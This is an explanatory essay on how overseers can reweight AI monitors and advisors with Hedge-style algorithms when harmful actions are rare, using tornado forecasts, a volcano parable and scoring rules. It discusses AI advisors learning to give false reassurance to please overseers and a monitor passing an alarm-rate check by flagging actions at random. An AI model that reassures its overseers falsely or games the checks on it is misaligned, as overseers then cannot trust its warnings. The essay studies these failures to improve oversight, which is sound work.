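# How overseers should reweight AI advisors whose costly errors are rare

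## What does it mean to reweight AI advisors?

Prediction with expert advice is a branch of machine learning theory about making a long series of similar choices. Several advisors give recommendations before each choice, and nobody knows beforehand which advisor deserves trust. The theory provides rules for shifting trust between advisors as their errors come to light, with proven limits on how much worse than the best advisor a person following them can do. It took shape in the late 1980s, and its textbook examples are stock forecasts and horse races.

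The advisors can also be AI systems, and the choice can be whether to let another AI system act. A coding agent is a language model that runs commands on a computer. Nearly all of its actions are harmless, but a few would delete a database or leak a password, so someone has to allow or block each one. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to make that decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company handed it to an automated classifier. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them.

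The classifier and the testers failed on somewhat different cases. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier let through. Blocking whenever either objected would have stopped 943 commands, against 937 for the classifier alone. The gain is small, but it shows why an overseer might want to consult more than one advisor. The speaker in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that oversight "needs to be an ensemble of monitors". Monitors also differ in the kind of error they make. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that watch other models for misbehaviour, found that most of them trade off missed misbehaviour against false alarms.

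An *overseer* is the person or system that hears the advisors, decides what to do and chooses how much weight to give each advisor. An *advisor* is an AI system that recommends an action or estimates its danger, and a *monitor* is an advisor that only watches for harm. The overseer usually finds out late whether the advisors were right. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews an interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, grades its severity and alerts staff, who then investigate. After the investigation, the overseer can compare each advisor's verdict with what happened and revise its trust in that advisor.

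### The game, round by round

The formal version has $K$ advisors and $T$ rounds, one round per action. Each round goes like this:

1. The overseer starts with a weight $w_i$ for each advisor $i$. The weights are never negative and sum to 1.
2. The advisors judge the action, and the overseer decides, giving each advisor influence in proportion to its weight.
3. The outcome comes in, and every advisor receives a loss $\ell_i$, the cost of having followed that advisor this time.
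4. The overseer's own loss is the weighted average, $\sum_i w_i \ell_i$.
5. The overseer changes the weights and moves on to the next action.

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1995) introduces the weighted average in step 4 with the example of a gambler who splits a fixed stake among friends who bet for him. His loss is the average of theirs, weighted by their shares of the stake. An overseer can't partly block a command, but it can draw one advisor at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follow that advisor's recommendation. The weighted average is then its expected loss. The overseer could take a weighted vote instead, but for yes-or-no predictions, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) guarantees the randomised version a long-run error rate half as large as the one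 it guarantees for the vote.

*Regret* is the overseer's total loss minus the total loss of the best single advisor in hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i} \;-\; \min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i}$$

The subscript $t$ marks the round. Regret is the extra loss the overseer incurs from not knowing at the start which advisor would be best in hindsight.

### The Hedge rule

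The standard way to carry out step 5 is a rule called Hedge. Multiply each weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_i}$, then rescale so that the weights sum to 1 again:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\, e^{-\eta \ell_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\eta \ell_j}}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly a loss changes a weight. In this example, $\eta = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, so a loss of 1 halves a weight before rescaling. Three advisors, A, B and C, each start with a third of the trust. An error counts as a loss of 1 and a correct verdict as a loss of 0.

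| Round | Weights before (A, B, C) | Losses (A, B, C) | Overseer's loss | Weights after (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |

In round 1 only B errs, so its weight drops from 1/3 to 1/6 while A and C keep theirs. Dividing each weight by the new sum, 5/6, gives 0.40 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.40 for C. Over the three rounds the overseer loses 1.48, A and B lose 1 each, and C loses 2. The overseer's regret is therefore 0.48, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the best advisors, A and B.

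A and B end with equal weights even though B erred first and A erred last. When advisors start with equal weights, Hedge's final weights depend only on each advisor's total loss, not on the order of the errors. B's weight fell to 0.20 but could recover to 0.40 because Hedge multiplies weights by positive numbers, which never reduces a weight to zero.

Suppose one advisor never errs, but the overseer doesn't know which. *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert* (Brânzei and Peres, 2018) describes a simple early rule for this case, which is to follow the majority of the advisors that have made no mistakes so far. Each mistake the overseer makes eliminates at least half of those remaining, so with $K$ advisors it makes at most $\log_2 K$ mistakes, or three with ten advisors. But if even the best advisor makes one mistake, the overseer can end up with no advisors left to follow. Littlestone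 and Warmuth's method, first published in 1989, reduces advisors' weights instead of eliminating them. After a mistake, it multiplies the weight of each advisor that was wrong by a fixed factor below 1. If the best advisor makes $m$ mistakes, the overseer makes at most a constant times $(\log K + m)$.

The mathematician Vladimir Vovk arrived at the same algorithm, and *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven, 2025) credits the general setting to both his 1990 work and Littlestone and Warmuth's. Vovk's later *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* presents the Weighted Majority Algorithm as a special case of what he calls the Aggregating Algorithm. Freund and Schapire then made the change that matters most for oversight. They let the loss be any number between 0 and 1 instead of just right or wrong, so that some errors can count more than others. They also gave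 the rule its name. They write the factor as $\beta^{\ell}$, which equals $e^{-\eta\ell}$ when $\beta = e^{-\eta}$.

The rule is still in use. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) adapts it to outcomes that arrive in batches, where the weights have to stay fixed until the whole batch is in, as they would for an overseer who learns the truth from a weekly audit. Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, apply a weighted-majority vote to a committee of language models and reweight the models after each response.

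### What a regret guarantee promises

The proof behind Hedge is short, and it shows where the guarantee comes from. Skip the rescaling for a moment and let the raw weights shrink. They start with a total of 1. Whenever the overseer suffers a loss, the advisors that caused it were carrying weight, so the total has to fall: in each round it shrinks by at least the fraction $(1-e^{-\eta})$ times the overseer's loss. (This step needs every loss to lie between 0 and 1.) Meanwhile the best advisor, with total loss $L^*$, still holds a raw weight of $e^{-\eta L^*}/K$, and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Putting the ceiling and the floor together gives

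$$\text{overseer's total loss} \;\le\; \frac{\eta L^* + \ln K}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

For the three-round example, the right-hand side is 3.58. The overseer lost 1.48 and could not have lost more than 3 in three rounds, so the guarantee is worthless over such a short run. It becomes informative over a long run. With a well-chosen learning rate, Freund and Schapire's bound on the regret for ten advisors over 10,000 rounds is about 217, or roughly 0.02 per round. The bound depends on the number of advisors only through its logarithm, so adding a few more raises it only slightly.

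The proof does not require the advisors to behave consistently. The bound holds even if an adversary picks each round's losses after seeing the current weights. This makes the theory attractive for AI advisors, whose behavior can change suddenly after an update or on an unfamiliar kind of task.

The method also works in practice. Vovk and Zhdanov (2009), in *Prediction With Expert Advice For The Brier Game*, treated eight bookmakers as advisors on 8,999 English football matches. They scored forecasts by squared error, updated the weights exactly as Hedge does with $\eta = 1$, and combined the forecasts with a method tailored to that score. The combined forecast's total loss can provably exceed the best bookmaker's by at most $\ln 8$, about 2.1. In the data, it stayed close to the leader's throughout, although the leader kept changing. Football is an easy test, though, because home wins, draws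 and away wins are all common and no single match can ruin the record.

The largest limit of this promise is that regret compares the overseer only with the best advisor available. If all ten advisors call every action safe, the overseer lets every harmful action through and has zero regret. Littlestone and Warmuth acknowledged that their method needs at least one advisor in the pool that can handle the input without many mistakes. Low regret is therefore no evidence of safety unless somebody has separately established that one of the advisors is good.

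Ordinary regret also compares the overseer only with single advisors. It leaves out combined rules such as "block if either the classifier or the user objects," which may do better than the classifier or the user alone. An easy fix is to add the combined rule to the pool as another advisor.

Regret is a total over all rounds, so it can stay small over 10,000 rounds even if the overseer does something terrible in one of them, provided the loss in that round stays within the required range of 0 to 1. This requirement is harmless when the worst possible loss is known and modest, since the overseer can divide all losses by it. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Shibukawa and Ito, 2026) studies what happens without such a limit, when rare and extremely large losses can occur.

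### Full and partial feedback

So far the overseer has had *full feedback*, meaning that it sees every advisor's loss in every round, including the losses of advisors it ignored. Full feedback is often easy to get in oversight because the advisors' verdicts are on record. Once the overseer knows that an action was harmful, it can score all ten advisors.

Under *partial feedback* the overseer sees only some of the losses. The classic case is the multi-armed bandit, where a player choosing among slot machines sees only the result of the machine they chose. Seeing fewer losses slows learning. The lower bounds on regret that Shibukawa and Ito collect grow like $\sqrt{T \log K}$ with full feedback and like $\sqrt{KT}$ for bandits. Ignoring constants, the bandit bound is about twice as large for ten advisors and about twelve times as large for a thousand.

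*Not-a-Bandit* (2025) studies how to choose among small draft models that propose text for a larger model to check. Hedge and its variants did better at this than bandit-style algorithms, which the paper attributes to using loss information from all the candidates. Feedback can also be scarcer. In one scheme in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026), the system asks for feedback on a language model only after that model has produced a set number of responses since the last request.

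When the overseer blocks an action, it may never find out whether the action would have caused harm. In that case, it can't score any of the advisors on that decision.

### The running example

This example shows why rare, costly errors make it hard to reweight advisors. Suppose ten advisors judge 10,000 actions. The *base rate* of harm is 1 in 1,000, so 10 actions are harmful and 9,990 are not. Letting a harmful action through counts as a loss of 1,000, and flagging a harmless one counts as a loss of 1 because of the delay. The overseer has full feedback, meaning it eventually learns whether each action was harmful.

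Two of the ten advisors matter most. The *Silent advisor* calls every action safe. The *Watchful advisor* catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, but both are only somewhat worse than what a real system achieves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the full classifier pipeline missed 17% of dangerous actions, based on just 52 real cases, and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones, based on 10,000 real tool calls.

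It misses 2 of the 10 harmful actions, for a loss of 2,000, and raises about 200 false alarms, for a loss of about 200.

| | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent advisor | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Watchful advisor | 2 | about 200 | about 202 | about 2,200 |

The Silent advisor is right 99.9% of the time and the Watchful advisor about 98% of the time, so the Watchful advisor makes about twenty times as many errors. But the Silent advisor's errors cost more than four times as much in total.

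## Why can reweighting end up favouring an advisor that never warns?

An overseer that only counts errors will prefer the Silent advisor to the Watchful one. Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884, about a century before anyone wrote down a rule like Hedge.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of that year Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which made the country's weather forecasts at the time, tried to predict tornadoes. Twice a day he studied a weather map and labelled each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools three months of these forecasts:

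| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley predicted none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of his 2,803 tornado forecasts, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. A letter in *Science* had already made the same point about "an ignoramus in tornado studies". This problem is now called the *accuracy paradox*, because always predicting that a rare event won't happen gives very high accuracy.

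Finley did know something about tornadoes. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, compare him with someone who issues 100 tornado predictions at random. That person would get about 2 hits by chance, while Finley had 28. Plain accuracy still ranks Finley below a forecaster who never predicts a tornado.

A forecaster that never warns misses all 51 tornadoes, the 28 that Finley predicted and the 23 that he missed. Finley made 95 errors: 72 false alarms and the same 23 misses. Since the 23 misses count against both, the comparison depends only on his 72 false alarms and 28 hits. If every error counts as 1, an advisor that warns makes fewer errors than one that never warns only when more than half of its warnings are right.

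That standard is hard to meet when harmful actions are rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, an advisor that catches 80% of the harmful ones can flag only about 1 in 1,250 harmless actions and still meet it. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code would fail at that base rate, because its published error rates imply about five false alarms for every harmful action it catches.

An advisor can even improve its accuracy by throwing information away. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, describes an adjustment that he says can count as a mild form of cheating. If Finley had tossed a coin after each tornado prediction and withdrawn the prediction on tails, he would have been left with about 14 hits, 37 false alarms and 37 misses. He would have correctly predicted half as many tornadoes, but his accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%.

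### Running Hedge on the record

Now give Hedge two advisors, Finley and the constant "no tornado", with equal starting weights and $\eta = 0.1$. Every error counts as a loss of 1. Finley ends with 95 errors and the constant forecaster with 51, so

$$\frac{w_{\text{Finley}}}{w_{\text{constant}}} = e^{-0.1\,(95-51)} = e^{-4.4} \approx 0.012$$

and Finley keeps about 1.2% of the total weight. Most of the damage came early. Murphy's monthly figures give Finley 44 errors in March against 13 for the constant forecaster, which already cuts his weight to about 4%. In May his eight-hour forecasts actually beat silence, with 8 errors to 14, but he had also begun issuing sixteen-hour forecasts, and those did worse, with 26 errors to 10.

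The problem here is the loss that the overseer fed into Hedge. The algorithm worked as designed. It moved the weight to the advisor with the lower total loss, and the overseer's regret is small.

Suppose instead that a missed tornado costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm. Finley's total becomes $72 + 23c$ and the constant forecaster's becomes $51c$. The two are equal when $28c = 72$, so Finley wins once a miss costs more than about 2.6 false alarms. The philosopher Charles Peirce published what amounts to the same calculation in 1884. His formula, which Rárosi, Boda and colleagues (2019) use in *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, gives the average benefit of a forecast as

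$$\frac{p \times \text{hits} - l \times \text{false alarms}}{N}$$

where $p$ is the profit from a hit, $l$ is the loss from a false alarm and $N$ is the number of forecasts. For Finley this is zero when $p/l = 72/28$.

The weights are very sensitive to how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. With $\eta$ still at 0.1, Finley ends with 1.2% of the weight if a miss counts as much as a false alarm, 77% if it counts three times as much and 99.9% if it counts five times as much. Stephenson writes that missing a tornado generally does more damage than a false alarm, and most people would probably put the ratio well above 3. But somebody has to choose the ratio, because a tally of right and wrong forecasts doesn't show what it should be. Choosing it well is a separate problem, and so is distinguishing skill from luck.

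The imbalance is far greater in the running example, where the Watchful advisor makes about 192 more errors than the Silent advisor. Its relative weight therefore falls to $e^{-19.2}$, or about 5 in a billion. An overseer that picks an advisor at random in proportion to the weights would then follow the Watchful advisor at most once in about 200 million actions, even though following it would do much less harm.

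People who test AI forecasters face the same problem. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that some questions almost always resolve "No", especially those asking whether a big institution will carry out an announced plan within three months. A model could do well on these by always predicting "No". Test designers can remove this advantage by balancing the questions. In one experiment, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) balanced its yes-or-no data so that a constant answer scored only 50%. An overseer can't set the proportion of harmful live actions in this way.

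### Wrong costs, or no events yet

Silence can win for two different reasons, and they need different cures.

One reason is that the overseer counts errors without weighting them by the harm they do. This happened to Finley. His forecasts covered 51 tornadoes, so there were enough events, but missing one counted no more against the constant forecaster than a false alarm would have. Collecting more data makes this worse. In the running example, each further thousand actions adds about 20 errors to the Watchful advisor's total and 1 to the Silent advisor's, which shrinks the Watchful advisor's relative weight by another factor of about 7.

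The other reason is that the overseer has the costs right but nothing has happened yet. The chance that the first 1,000 actions include no harmful one is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

In that case the Silent advisor has a perfect record and the Watchful advisor has about 20 false alarms. If each costs 1 and $\eta = 0.1$, the Watchful advisor's weight falls to $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the Silent advisor's. Better scoring does not help at this stage. The overseer could raise the cost of a miss from 1,000 to a million and the weights would be exactly the same, because nobody has missed anything. (How much a clean record of this length should count for is a separate question.)

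Unlike the first problem, this one can correct itself. When the first harmful action arrives, the Silent advisor takes a loss of 1,000. There is an 80% chance that the Watchful advisor avoids that loss, in which case the weights shift back towards it by an amount that depends on the learning rate. This is reassuring only if the overseer can survive the loss and still has a Watchful advisor to turn to.

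### The queen and the volcano

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a parable about a court that had neither. Zvi Mowshowitz, who disagrees with much of it, reprints it in his response, *Rock is Strong*. A queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. The warning signs are subtle, so she founds a learned society to watch for them. Some members honestly try to read the signs. Others belong to a cult and secretly consult a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" on it.

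Now and then an honest member reports that the lava looks odd. Nothing happens, so the queen punishes the false alarm and promotes the confident cultists. After five hundred years, every advisor is a cultist, so when the ground shakes, they all check the rock and everyone dies.

Nobody in this story has to change their mind. The honest members don't turn into cultists; they just lose their places to them. Biologists have a standard model of this kind of selection, the replicator dynamic, in which a type grows when it does better than the population average and shrinks when it does worse. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) sets out how closely it resembles rules like Hedge. When the learning rate is small, the Hedge update is approximately

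$$w_i^{\text{new}} \approx w_i\left[1 - \eta\,(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})\right]$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the weighted average loss. Read $w_i$ as the share of society members who are of type $i$ and this is the queen's court. The connection runs in the other direction too. According to *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016), Chastain and colleagues described evolution itself as a game that a multiplicative weights algorithm solves.

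Even weak selection against false alarms can let the cult take over. Suppose the cult starts with 1 member in 100. Each year 2% of the honest members raise a false alarm and lose their posts, and the two groups refill the vacancies in proportion to their numbers. After 500 years the honest members make up about 0.4% of the society. This doesn't require bad luck, since the chance that the volcano stays quiet for that long is $0.999^{500}$, or 61%.

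In the parable, the queen set the right penalty for missing an eruption, but no eruption had happened when she made her promotions. She could have made the penalty as large as the value of every life on the island and still promoted the same people, because nobody had missed an eruption. Her court is also harsher than Hedge, because people who lose their posts are gone, while Hedge never reduces a weight to zero.

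Alexander's second worry is false confidence. Suppose a rule of thumb already makes you 99.9% sure that nothing is wrong. You ask several experts, they all agree, and you become 99.999% sure. But if the experts were privately using the same rule, you learned nothing and should have stayed at 99.9%.

In the running example, the Watchful advisor calls 20% of harmful actions and 98% of harmless ones safe, so its "safe" verdict cuts the odds of harm to about a fifth. If three equally accurate advisors with independent errors all call an action safe, the chance of harm falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 118,000. If the three are really the Silent advisor under different names, the chance is still 1 in 1,000.

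### Mowshowitz's response

Mowshowitz blames the queen because she asked for warnings but rewarded reassurance, so she got reassurance. His version adds the words "TELL THE QUEEN" to the rock. He compares her to someone who punishes a machine learning algorithm for approving bad drugs and then finds that it no longer approves any. Alexander describes the queen weeding out advisors, but Mowshowitz's version implies that they can also adapt to her. AI advisors could likewise learn to reassure if developers trained them on the losses that set their weights.

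He also worries less about false confidence. If a rule is right 99.9% of the time, he argues, you should assume that the experts know it and rely on it, so their agreement should hardly change your estimate. He worries more about a 90% rule, because the experts' agreement could plausibly push your estimate well above 90% when they have only followed the rule. This seems right for someone who knows how the experts think. An overseer that receives only verdicts has a harder time, because on any single action a "safe" from the Silent advisor looks the same as a "safe" from the Watchful one.

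The difference does show over many actions, and Mowshowitz's best suggestion uses it. The queen should work out how often alarms ought to go off and get suspicious when they don't. The Watchful advisor flags 2% of harmless actions, so it has only a 0.2% chance of staying quiet through 300 of them. An overseer could therefore pick out the Silent advisor within a few hundred actions, without waiting for any harm. But an advisor could pass this check by flagging 2% of actions at random.

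To catch that, the queen needs to know whether the alarms are accurate. Mowshowitz proposes occasionally dumping something strange-smelling beside the volcano to see who reports it. He also proposes setting up three separate departments and punishing any department that stays silent when the other two warn. The punishment would only work early on, since the rule never applies once the cult controls two of the departments.

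### When is silence the right answer to buy?

Mowshowitz goes further and argues that an advisor that never warns is sometimes the better one to hire. Another of Alexander's characters is a weatherman in a port town whose secret rule is to always predict no hurricane. One finally comes, and many people die. Mowshowitz imagines that when the other forecasters warn of a hurricane, the chance of one is still only 2%. In that case the town is better off ignoring their warnings, and the weatherman's advice helps it.

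Medical statisticians have a rule that can test this. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives it as acting on a warning only when the probability of harm is above

$$\frac{L}{L+P}$$

where $L$ is the loss from acting when nothing was wrong and $P$ is the profit from acting when something was. At 2%, staying in port pays only if avoiding a hurricane is worth more than 49 needless cancellations. For a few cargo ships it may not be, and for a harbour full of people it surely is, so Mowshowitz's conclusion depends on facts the story leaves out. The Watchful advisor's warnings are right slightly less than 4% of the time. They are worth acting on if a missed harmful action costs more than about 25 false alarms, and in the running example it costs 1,000.

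Silence also isn't the only constant answer. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning*, a 2025 study of liver transplant patients, compares its model with treating nobody and with treating everybody. For an overseer, treating everybody means blocking every action. In the running example that costs 9,990, almost the same as the Silent advisor's 10,000. Which option is cheapest depends on the cost of a miss:

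| Cost of one missed harmful action, in false alarms | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below about 25 | Follow the Silent advisor |
| About 25 to 4,900 | Follow the Watchful advisor |
| Above about 4,900 | Block everything |

Mowshowitz makes an exception for existential risks, such as an unsafe artificial general intelligence. The table supports this exception, because never warning is the worst of the three when a miss does that much harm.

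His strongest example in favour of silence is a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin. Over her career she sees 160,000 people and misses three fatal cancers, one of which nobody could have prevented. Finding the other two would have meant investigating 80,000 patients for each life saved, with the false positives and needless treatment that involves. But being right that often doesn't settle whether silence is justified. A former lifeguard commented under the post that perhaps 1 in 100,000 of their glances at the pool found someone drowning, so a lifeguard who always assumed nobody was drowning would also be right about 99.999% of the time.

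In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens or doesn't, so always giving the same answer has a price. Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* describes a trading program that only bets that things won't happen. On Polymarket, 73.3% of questions resolve "No", so a "No" contract that pays $1 loses money on average if it costs 75 cents. The bot's creator therefore set it to buy only at 65 cents or less, but according to the headline he keeps losing money.

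Betting on unlikely events has gone worse. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examines more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, another prediction market. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost a great deal on average, while buyers of some expensive contracts made a small profit. So betting on the likely outcome can be profitable, but only when other people overpay for the unlikely one. An overseer doesn't need to pay an advisor to always predict the likely outcome. If silence is the best policy, the overseer can stop consulting advisors and save the expense.

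*The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center* (Corfidi, 1999) describes how the US government kept the word "tornado" out of its forecasts for half a century. The Signal Corps imposed the ban, which kept Finley's predictions from the public after 1886. Its chief believed that the predictions would eventually cause more fear than tornadoes did. The Weather Bureau took over the forecasts and kept the ban until 1938. One of its directors in Oklahoma thought that damp storm shelters had killed more people than all the tornadoes in history.

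Later events suggest that warnings didn't do enough harm to justify silence, although the evidence is thin. In March 1948 a tornado hit Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma without warning, causing over $10 million in damage and several injuries. Five days later two officers at the base forecast another. It came that evening and did $6 million in damage, but it injured nobody. Still, a good forecast isn't always enough to prevent deaths. In March 1952 an outbreak that the Weather Bureau had largely predicted killed 204 people, which Corfidi attributes partly to poor communication and preparation.

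The long silence may also have done harm that the break-even figures leave out, because an advisor that nobody consults has little chance to improve. Corfidi finds that forecasters made little progress on tornadoes in the 1890s and early 1900s, when the subject attracted little interest in the United States.

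## How should a missed catastrophe be scored against a false alarm?

Hedge moves weight towards whichever advisor has the lower total loss, so the overseer has to decide what counts as a loss. Counting all errors equally favours the Silent advisor, while assigning a loss of 1,000 to a miss favours the Watchful one. Other scores seem to avoid the need to choose a loss for a miss.

Three common scores need only a verdict of "safe" or "harmful" from the advisor. The error count adds up misses and false alarms, and the cost-weighted loss does the same but gives more weight to each miss. The Peirce skill score is the share of harmful actions an advisor catches minus the share of harmless actions it flags, so a perfect advisor scores 1.

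The Brier score and the logarithmic score both use the advisor's probability $q$ that the action is harmful and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the action turns out harmful and 0 if not. The Brier score is the squared difference between $q$ and $y$. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to what happened.

The Watchful advisor gives verdicts, so they have to be turned into probabilities first. Over 10,000 actions it raises about 208 alarms, of which 8 are right, so an alarm means a 3.85% chance of harm. It passes about 9,792 actions, of which 2 are harmful, so a "safe" means a 0.02% chance. Probabilities like these, which match the actual frequencies, are *calibrated*. The Silent advisor states 0 every time. With $M$ misses among $n_1$ harmful actions and $F$ false alarms among $n_0$ harmless ones, the five scores are:

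| Score | Formula | Watchful advisor | Silent advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error count | $M + F$ | about 202 | 10 |
| Cost-weighted loss | $1000M + F$ | about 2,200 | 10,000 |
| Peirce skill score (higher is better) | $1 - M/n_1 - F/n_0$ | 0.78 | 0 |
| Brier score, average per action | $(q-y)^2$ | 0.00097 | 0.00100 |
| Logarithmic score, average per action | $-\ln q$ if harmful, $-\ln(1-q)$ if harmless | 0.0053 | infinite |

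The Silent advisor does better only on the error count. The Watchful advisor's Brier score is just 3% better, and only because it reports its uncertainty. If it stated 100% with every alarm and 0% otherwise, its Brier score would equal its error rate, about 0.020, and the Silent advisor would have a much better score.

### The case for the Peirce score

Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only skill score in the forecasting literature that suits rare and severe events. They require a score to give no credit for successes that a random guesser would also get, to treat the events as fixed and judge the forecasts against them, and to penalize a miss more than a false alarm.

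The second requirement rules out any score that includes the share of warnings that come true, such as F1, which dominates in natural language processing and combines that share with the share of events caught. A forecaster's job is to fit the forecasts to the world, and Ebert and Milne dismiss as a joke the excuse that more tornadoes would have improved the score. Excluding such scores seems fair for measuring skill, but an overseer whose staff must investigate every alarm still has good reason to track how many are real.

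For the third requirement, they compare two forecasters who each make 6 errors in 511 forecasts. One has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the other has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. Both are right 98.8% of the time. The Heidke skill score, a popular measure that adjusts accuracy for the correct forecasts expected by chance, gives both 0.619. The Peirce score gives 0.823 to the forecaster with 1 miss and 0.498 to the one with 5.

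The choice of score can change when a warning system warns. Ebert and Milne re-examine a method of avalanche forecasting that finds similar past days and warns if at least $k$ of them had an avalanche. On Swiss data, the Peirce score is highest at $k = 2$ and the Heidke score at $k = 3$. On Scottish data, the Peirce score is highest at $k = 3$ and the Heidke score at $k = 5$. More than two thirds of the warnings on the Swiss data were false at every setting, so accuracy there would be highest if $k$ were set so high that the system never warned.

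Stephenson adds that a forecaster can't raise the Peirce score just by forecasting "no event" more often. The coin toss that improved Finley's accuracy halves his Peirce score, from 0.52 to 0.26.

### Where the Peirce score gets its prices

The Peirce score weights a miss according to the base rate. In the running example, each miss deducts 1/10 from a perfect score and each false alarm deducts 1/9,990, so a miss counts as much as 999 false alarms. The Peirce score is therefore equivalent to a cost-weighted loss whose cost for a miss is the number of harmless actions per harmful one. The Peirce score agrees so well with the cost-weighted loss here only because the example happens to use a cost of 1,000 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000. For Finley's tornado forecasts, the Peirce score counts a miss as much as 54 false alarms.

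Rarity is a poor guide to harm. If leaked passwords became ten times as common, the Peirce score's penalty for missing one would fall by about nine tenths, although each leak would do as much damage as before. Ebert and Milne accept that this dependence on rarity becomes a drawback when severe events are common.

The penalty for a miss also depends on how the overseer groups actions. If it scores sessions of 100 actions instead of single actions, and harmful actions occur independently, about 9.5% of sessions contain at least one. The penalty for a miss then drops from 999 false alarms to fewer than 10. Ebert and Milne describe a related difficulty with avalanche forecasts. A forecast for a large region is less informative, but a forecast for a small region concerns a rarer event and tends to produce more false alarms.

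An advisor maximises its expected Peirce score by flagging every action it rates as more dangerous than average. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that means flagging any action with a probability of catastrophe above 0.1%. Ebert and Milne acknowledge that the score encourages more overforecasting than the Heidke score does, and regard this as a consequence of penalising misses heavily. Stephenson counts it as a weakness that false alarms barely lower the score when correct "no event" forecasts are very numerous. If the Watchful advisor tripled its false alarms to 600, its score would fall only from 0.78 to 0.74.

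Two practical problems remain for an overseer. The Peirce score is undefined until the first harmful action, because it divides by the number of harmful actions. After that it stays uncertain for a long time. Stephenson's formula for its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{n_1} + \frac{A(1-A)}{n_0}}$$

where $H$ is the share of harmful actions caught and $A$ is the share of harmless ones flagged. For the Watchful advisor this gives about 0.13, and practically all of it comes from the ten harmful actions. Another 10,000 harmless ones would barely reduce it.

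### What makes a score proper

A score for probabilities is *proper* if an advisor expects to do best by stating what it believes. Suppose it believes that the chance of harm is $p$ but states $q$. Its expected loss is

$$p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0)$$

where $S(q,y)$ is the score for stating $q$ when the outcome is $y$. The score is proper if $q = p$ makes this as small as possible, and strictly proper if no other $q$ does equally well. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, in 1950. His score passes the test because its expected value works out as

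$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The advisor can do nothing about the first term, and the second is zero only when it is honest.

Some natural-looking scores discourage honest forecasts. One is *absolute error*, the unsquared gap between $q$ and $y$. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) point out that an advisor minimises its expected loss under this score by stating 0 whenever it thinks the event less likely than not. After an alarm, the Watchful advisor would expect a loss of 0.074 for honestly stating 3.85% and only 0.0385 for stating 0, so an overseer that used absolute error would reward it for acting like the Silent advisor.

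The cost-weighted loss is also proper, as long as the overseer makes the decision itself. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) notes that any set of costs produces a proper score when the decision-maker takes the best action given the stated probability. If a miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 1, the best action is to block whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 1,001. An honest probability then leads to the decision with the lowest expected loss, but so does any other probability on the same side of the threshold. An advisor that says 3.85% therefore gets the same score as one that says 90%.

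Counting errors amounts to using the same score with a threshold of 50%. Both of the Watchful advisor's probabilities are well below 50%, so an overseer minimising errors would allow everything, however honest and calibrated the advisor was.

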